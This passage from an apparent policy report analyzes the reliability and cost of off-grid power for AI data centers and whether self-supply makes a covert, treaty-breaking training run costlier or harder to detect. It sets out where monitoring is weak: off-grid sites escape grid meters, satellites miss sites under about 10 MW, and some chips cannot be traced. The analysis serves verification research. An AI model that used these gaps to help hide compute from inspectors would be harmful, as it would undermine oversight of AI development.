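Axios reported that the gas turbines at an off-grid data center in Virginia went down for 24 hours in July 2026, and the site switched to diesel generators during heavy wildfire smoke. Axios didn't name the site. The only operating Virginia site in Cleanview's June report was Vantage's 132 MW plant in Sterling, which has run on eight turbines since September 2025 because the local utility couldn't connect it for years.

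A single 24-hour outage in a year would limit the turbines' availability to at most 99.7 percent, below the grid's average of about 99.93 percent. Spare turbines don't help if all the turbines stop at once, so a site that can't tolerate interruptions may also need diesel generators, as this one did.

The reports from Abilene are more serious but harder to interpret. Axios says the campus reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Cooling can fail at any data center, however it gets its power, and no public account shows which outages began in the gas plant.

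Crusoe and the battery recycling company Redwood Materials run a data center in Sparks, Nevada, on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported measured availability of 99.2 percent over seven months, or about 40 hours of downtime. That is respectable for training but well below the grid's average, and the site is far smaller than the gas-powered campuses.

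### The dispute over off-grid power

The energy investor Jigar Shah calls off-grid generation "a flimsy way to deploy AI" and predicts that much of the forecast capacity will never be built. Okoye says power engineers doubt off-grid sites will meet their reliability targets. He compares the sites to the unused fiber-optic cable left over from the dot-com boom. Occam Edge counts only 12 projects, with 10.6 GW of announced capacity, that use mainly on-site power.

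Doubts about reliability can raise the price of power even if the plants work well, because lenders charge more for risk. In the earlier engine example, raising investors' required return from 10 percent to 12 percent would add about $5 per MWh to the cost of power. Some lenders might refuse to lend. S&P Global Ratings has downgraded Oracle to one step above junk, citing its heavy data center spending, which includes on-site power.

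Gas plant downtime is often overstated. S&P Global's estimates for breakdowns and maintenance total 9 percent of the year, but the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that gas plants typically spend a third or more of the year down for maintenance. At that rate, a site would need at least 50 percent extra capacity just to replace the units that are out on an average day. The higher figure may include time when plants stand idle because the grid doesn't need them.

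Developers reply that the alternative is often no power at all. Crusoe told the turbine maker Boom that it had bought every turbine it could get and still had racks of chips it couldn't power. Developers also count on training runs to tolerate interruptions. Holbrook and colleagues point out that some buyers now accept less backup even on the grid. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, for example, has no on-site generation or battery backup for its AI chips because Microsoft considers the local utility reliable enough.

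This answer is convincing for training but less convincing for sites that serve customers, where an outage interrupts service. The highest estimates of revenue per gigawatt are for serving customers, so a developer can't assume both that revenue and a training site's tolerance for outages. Fairwater can do without backup only because its location has a strong grid, which partly supports the skeptics.

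Some of the newer plants include more battery capacity than the third of peak load assumed in the earlier cost estimate. Williams's 350 MW plant for Meta in Bowling Green, Ohio, will have 339 MW of batteries. Liberty Energy, another supplier, says that batteries average half of gas capacity across its data center customers. Batteries at half of capacity would cost about $5 to $17 per MWh, and at the Bowling Green ratio about $9 to $32.

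### Cost and speed against plan

| Site | On-site plant | Schedule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Rented turbines and engines | About four months to first power | Connected to the grid by July 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | 69 temporary turbines, 1,775 MW | Installation began a month after the site purchase | Turbines must go by mid-2027, lawsuit continuing |
| Abilene | First ten turbines, 360 MW | 13 months from the first turbine order | Complete, but with reported outages |
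| Shackelford County | More than 500 engines | About a year from the supply deal at best | Not running by September 10, 2026 |
| Project Jupiter | 2.45 GW of fuel cells | Pipeline planned for August 2026 | First gas likely eight or nine months late |
| New Albany | Two 200 MW plants | Planned for the third quarter of 2026 | First plant on time, estimated cost up |
| Vineland | 400 MW of engines, probably now fuel cells | Planned for 2026 | Permit problems, a fine and a change of equipment |

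Size and location explain these results better than the type of generator does. The fastest projects were modest in size or started in places where they could run before they had full permits. The table can't show how often on-site plants succeed, because companies publicize their successes and projects canceled before construction may go unreported. It includes well-known failures because lawsuits and permit hearings leave public records.

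Prices are even scarcer. Fowlie, citing the New York Times, puts Meta's ten-year contract with Williams in New Albany at $140 to $160 per MWh. That is at least $15 above the top of the $95 to $125 range calculated earlier for engines and small turbines, and the plant's high construction cost can explain the difference. At $4,000 to $4,500 per kilowatt, recovered over ten years at 10 percent, capital comes to $87 to $99 per MWh. Adding $40 for fuel and $9 for maintenance gives $136 to $148. The match is approximate because the reported price may not include gas.

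Industrial power in Ohio costs about $82 per MWh, including the rise in capacity prices, so Meta pays a premium of about $60 to $80 per MWh over grid power. For 400 MW at an 85 percent load factor, that is $170 million to $230 million a year. If a chip-hour earns $0.48 in profit, Meta would need a head start of 17 months to justify paying a $75 premium for ten years. AEP Ohio only resumed signing agreements in July 2025, and a grid connection typically takes at least three years, so Meta probably gained about two years and made a reasonable choice even at that modest profit.

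Nebius's fuel cell contract suggests a similar price. It sets service fees of up to $2.6 billion over ten years, with about 250 MW guaranteed. If the fees cover only the first 328 MW of fuel cells, they come to about $119 per MWh with constant use of the guaranteed 250 MW, or $140 at an 85 percent load factor. Gas would add about $26 per MWh if the fees exclude it. The price would be lower if the $2.6 billion also covers later phases.

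These two contracts are too few to establish a typical price, but both suggest that real projects can cost more than estimates based on equipment prices. Buyers can best limit this risk by choosing a site that needs little new pipeline and can reuse its generators later.

The speed advantage may also be shrinking. Williams began operating its first New Albany plant about 17 months after publishing its plan for the site. Argus Media's *Williams to supply gas, power to meet Ohio demand* (2026) reports that the company's next Ohio project, a 340 MW plant announced in February 2026, won't start operating until the second half of 2028, at least 29 months after the announcement.

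## Whether self-supply makes a covert training run more expensive

Nobody has published the costs of a covert training run, so the added cost of self-supply has to be inferred from declared data centers. A self-supplied covert run would probably cost more than a declared run on grid power, but part of the difference would come from secrecy rather than from generating electricity. Attributing the whole difference to self-supply makes on-site power look like a bigger obstacle than it is.

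### Three baselines

Electricity for a self-supplied covert run costs more than grid power for a declared run. In the models and contracts discussed earlier, the difference is mostly $20 to $75 per MWh for a large American site.

Self-supply does not make a covert training run more expensive than a declared run at a site that also generates its own power, because both operators buy the same engines and burn the same gas. This comparison is becoming more realistic as more American developers build their own gas plants.

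Hiding a training run would add costs even if it used grid power. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that one form of evasion makes a large run about three times as expensive. On a $3 billion project, that would be an extra $6 billion, far more than any plausible electricity premium. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) likewise finds that supplying power is feasible but that concealment adds large costs and delays.

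### The premium at 100 MW

A site that draws a constant 100 MW uses 876,000 MWh a year, so a premium of $20 to $75 per MWh adds about $18 million to $66 million a year.

The data center itself costs far more than a year's premium for self-supplied power. The *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permits, gives a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networking. The cost per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling, is typically $30 billion. A 100 MW site therefore costs about $3 billion, and a year's premium is 0.6 to 2.2 percent of that.

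Annual costs are a fairer comparison, because a data center's capital cost covers several years of use. Epoch AI also models a grid-supplied data center that costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment. A site with 100 MW of facility power has about 79 MW of such equipment. The model assumes 71 percent utilization, so running constantly at full load would take more electricity. Including that extra electricity, the site would cost about $700 million a year on grid power, and the self-supply premium would add 3 to 9 percent.

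Other assumptions change this share somewhat. Electricity is about 7 percent of the annual cost in Epoch AI's model, but Rabobank puts it at 10 to 15 percent of a data center's total cost of ownership. On Rabobank's figures, a $75 premium would add 8 to 12 percent. A shorter chip life lowers the share. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes three years of operation because data center chips often last only that long. In Epoch AI's model, that lifespan raises the annual cost to about $13 million per megawatt, so the premium adds only 2 to 6 percent.

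These premiums spread the cost of the power plant over many years, but a covert operator might use the plant for only one run. Charging the whole plant to that run gives an upper bound of roughly $260 million to $500 million, before subtracting any resale value. The lower figure is for the engine plant in the earlier worked example, at $2,590 per kilowatt of peak load. The higher figure uses Holbrook and colleagues' estimate of $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment and assumes that all 100 MW goes to computing.

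| Power plant | Cost of the plant | Cost of the matching data center | Plant as a share of the data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines for 100 MW of facility power | $260 million | $3.0 billion | 9% |
| Off-grid plant for 100 MW of computing equipment | $500 million | $3.8 billion | 13% |

Even this bound slightly overstates the extra cost. In a one-year run, gas and maintenance for the engine plant would cost about $41 million, but the site would avoid a grid bill of about $81 million, so the net extra cost is about $40 million less than the price of the plant. Selling the engines afterward for half their original price would reduce the extra cost by another $130 million.

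Other estimates of data center costs support the same result as Epoch AI's. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com report, cites estimates of $35 billion per gigawatt from the research firm Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. On those figures, the power plant would cost 4 to 14 percent as much as the data center.

### The premium for a given amount of training

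Proposed treaties usually limit training by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, so the premium can also be calculated for a run of a given size. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 20,000 H100 chips roughly two years. Including cooling, the chips would draw 32 MW on average.

Running a 32 MW data center for 740 days would take about 568,000 MWh, so a premium of $20 to $75 per MWh would add $11 million to $43 million to the cost of the run. By Epoch AI's figures, the data center would cost about $960 million, so the total premium is 1 to 4 percent of the capital cost. Using twice as many chips for half as long would not change the total premium, because the run would need the same amount of energy.

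Existing proposals set limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). With the same chips and efficiency, a run at the lowest limit would need about a thousandth of the energy, or 568 MWh. Even a premium of $200 per MWh would add only about $114,000. The cost of electricity would therefore be even less of an obstacle to breaking a treaty with a lower limit.

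### The premium at 10 MW

Small plants need proportionally more spare capacity, and they usually cost more per kilowatt. A 10 MW site using 5 MW engines needs two running and two spare to match the grid's reliability. If the engines cost $1,850 per kilowatt and the owner recovers the capital over ten years at 10 percent, power costs about $150 per MWh with gas at $7.70 per million Btu. Power from the small turbine plants that Newkirk and colleagues model costs $250 to $300 per MWh at the same gas price.

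Industrial power in the US averages roughly $92 per MWh, so the premium for self-supply is about $58 to $208 per MWh. The site uses 87,600 MWh a year, so self-supply would add $5 million to $18 million to its annual power cost. The next table compares this site with the 100 MW site, using Epoch AI's costs per megawatt for both.

| | 100 MW site | 10 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Premium per MWh | $20 to $75 | $58 to $208 |
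| Premium per year | $18 million to $66 million | $5 million to $18 million |
| Annual cost of the data center on grid power | About $700 million | About $70 million |
| Premium as a share of annual cost | 3 to 9% | 7 to 26% |
| Capital cost of the data center | $3 billion | $300 million |

The premium is no longer negligible at this scale. At the high end, it would add a quarter to annual costs, which would matter to most companies, but that figure assumes turbines that a 10 MW site would be unlikely to choose. With gas at $4, power from gas engines would cost about $118 per MWh, a premium of about $26 per MWh, or 3 percent of annual costs. The table probably also understates the cost of the data center, because small sites lose economies of scale in buildings and equipment too.

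Charging the whole plant to one run has a bigger effect. Four engines would cost $37 million, or 12 percent of the data center's capital cost. If small plants cost more per kilowatt, as in the scaling rule Newkirk and colleagues apply to turbines, the upper bound from the 100 MW site becomes about $107 million, or 36 percent of the data center's capital cost. The operator could recover some of this by reselling the equipment.

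A pipeline could add even more. The $120 million branch line in the earlier gas example would cost more than the power plant itself.

### Where the premium could matter

Declared developers accept the premium because they get power sooner. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that time to power matters most to a data center's returns and that energy costs are secondary. A covert operator may not get power as quickly, because the fastest projects depend on dealing openly with equipment makers, permit offices and pipeline companies, all of which keep records.

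A delay could easily cost more than the electricity premium. At a 10 percent cost of capital, a finished $3 billion site costs its owner $300 million for each year it stands idle, so an 11-week delay would cost as much as a year of the highest premium for 100 MW. But the cost of delay comes from secrecy, and a covert site waiting for transformers or a grid connection would bear it too.

Losing the grid as backup matters less for training. A site with 99 percent uptime loses up to 88 hours a year, which wastes about $7 million of a $700 million annual cost. If the site were down 10 percent of the year, the waste would be $70 million, more than the highest premium. Too few off-grid sites have published outage records to rule out that much downtime.

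The premium is also larger where grid power is cheap, as in New Mexico. Where a grid connection is also quick, the operator pays the premium only for secrecy, because self-supply doesn't let it start sooner.

Expensive gas could raise the premium much more. At the $150 per MWh used earlier to illustrate countries with costly gas, power for a 100 MW site would cost $131 million more a year, or 19 percent of the site's annual cost. That would deter some companies, but it would be less likely to stop a government that considered the model strategically important. A government might also have cheaper sources of power than imported gas.

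The claim that the premium is negligible is therefore mostly right for a large American site. It is weaker for small sites and for countries that import expensive gas, where the premium might change the operator's choice of location or power source but would rarely stop a run that was otherwise worth the cost and risk.

### Electricity as a signal

In an early paper on AI treaties, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list energy monitoring among five verification methods that a country could use without the suspected country's approval. They cite as a precedent economists who compared China's energy use with its reported economic growth. They warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations and that no single method is foolproof.

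Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more doubtful. They calculate that a data center with 5,000 H100 chips needs about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and consider this too small to be a useful signal. They also think a state could, with difficulty, covertly set up hundreds of megawatts for a training run spread over several sites.

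More efficient chips will weaken the signal further. Scher and Thiergart cite a roughly 1.6-fold yearly improvement in computing per watt. At that rate, computing that needs 100 MW today would need 39 MW in two years and just under 10 MW in five. The electricity premium for the same amount of training would shrink in proportion.

Parshall is more optimistic about detecting sites that use the grid. In a measured sample of buildings that draw more than 50 kW on average, fewer than 1 percent have the nearly constant demand that AI training produces, so inspectors would have a short list to check. Utilities have found other hidden loads. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850,000 MWh a year by the early 2010s. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

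The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions about who controls the electricity data. Parshall assumes that monitors can trust measurements from the grid and from customers' meters, which is reasonable for a government enforcing its own rules. Koopmanschap and Barten, like Scher and Thiergart, consider agreements between states, where the suspected government may control the utility. A covert run backed by that government might not need to leave the grid, in which case it would have no extra power cost.

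Grid monitoring does not cover off-grid sites, which Parshall leaves for later work. Koopmanschap and Barten call off-grid generation a relatively straightforward way to avoid such monitoring, and add that policies asking data centers to bring their own generation may make the practice normal. Monitors who treat every off-grid data center as suspicious would then have to investigate many ordinary businesses.

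### What monitors can still see

Self-supply moves much of the evidence from the utility to others, such as fuel suppliers and permitting agencies. An engine plant that supplies 100 MW burns about 20 million cubic feet of gas a day, which someone has to sell and deliver. In the United States, the plant generally needs an air permit. Parshall also notes that industrial sites with their own generation report their output monthly, and that grid operators meter any power they export. A fully off-grid site exports no power, but it still needs fuel.

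Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, remain mostly detectable by satellite unless someone actively conceals them. The main evidence comes from a computer program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. The smaller group had only four sites, so the exact threshold is uncertain, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on a single analysis.

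Cooling equipment is usually the clearest sign, because computing produces the same heat whatever the source of its electricity. On-site generators give observers more equipment to look for. Epoch AI estimated the Abilene campus's power from its substations, cooling units and gas turbines, among other evidence. Six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

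Public tracking of AI data centers has improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for December 3 was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

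Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and finds many of them through news reports and permits, so the missing half isn't necessarily hidden. But these methods work best on companies that aren't trying to hide. Even at xAI's well-known site in Southaven, outsiders took months to establish how many turbines were there. Koopmanschap and Barten say monitors can't rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw roughly 10 to 100 MW.

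### Cost and deterrence

Parshall uses a simple condition from research on arms inspections to describe when a rational actor would break an agreement. The actor evades only if

P < G / (G + L)

P is the chance of being caught, G is the gain from an undetected run, and L is the penalty if monitors catch it. A power premium can be added as a cost, c, that the operator pays in either case. The condition becomes

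P < (G − c) / (G + L)

Suppose, for illustration, that the gain from evasion and the penalty for being caught are each worth $10 billion. Without a premium, evasion is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is below 50 percent. Paying the highest premium on 100 MW for two years costs about $131 million and lowers that threshold to 49.3 percent. Writing off a $500 million power plant instead lowers it to 47.5 percent.

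Better detection raises the expected cost of a covert training run much more than self-supply does. In this example, each extra percentage point in the chance of being caught adds $200 million to the operator's expected cost, which is more than the two-year premium for self-supplied power. Expensive electricity therefore won't reliably deter treaty violations, and monitors can't rely on electricity records to find them.

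Combining several signals can raise the chance of detection. Three independent methods that each had a 40 percent chance of finding a site would together have a 78 percent chance. In practice, the methods are not fully independent, because a smaller site draws less power, needs less cooling and employs fewer people, which weakens several signals at once.

| Signal | What it can show about a self-supplied site | Main limit |
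|---|---|---|
| Grid and utility meters | Power that the site imports or exports | No information if the site is off-grid |
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment and generators | Much less reliable below about 10 MW or with active concealment |
| Fuel, equipment and permit records | Gas deliveries, generator orders and expected emissions | Depends on companies and governments sharing them |
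| Chip tracking | Where new AI chips go after they leave the factory | Misses chips sold before tracking began |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What the people who build and run the site know | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |

Chip tracking depends least on how a site gets its power. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers but expect chip tracking to be more reliable, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips and most data center power goes to other kinds of computing. The main gap is in chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that monitors might be unable to trace about a million of the 20.2 million chips made so far. If each drew as much power as an H100, together they would need about 1 GW.

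In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three use either security features built into the chips or separate devices attached to them, and the others rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public records as supplements because they consider them less robust. Many of the technical layers still need years of development, so an agreement signed soon would depend more heavily on people, inspections and satellite images.

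Electricity measurements may be most useful at sites that have already been declared. Baker and colleagues list power sensors among the devices that could check whether a data center's reported work matches its actual computing. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) find that readings from a facility's meter can reveal training and that masking the pattern is costly. Inspectors could install the same meters between an on-site power plant and its data center, so a declared site wouldn't escape this check by generating its own power.
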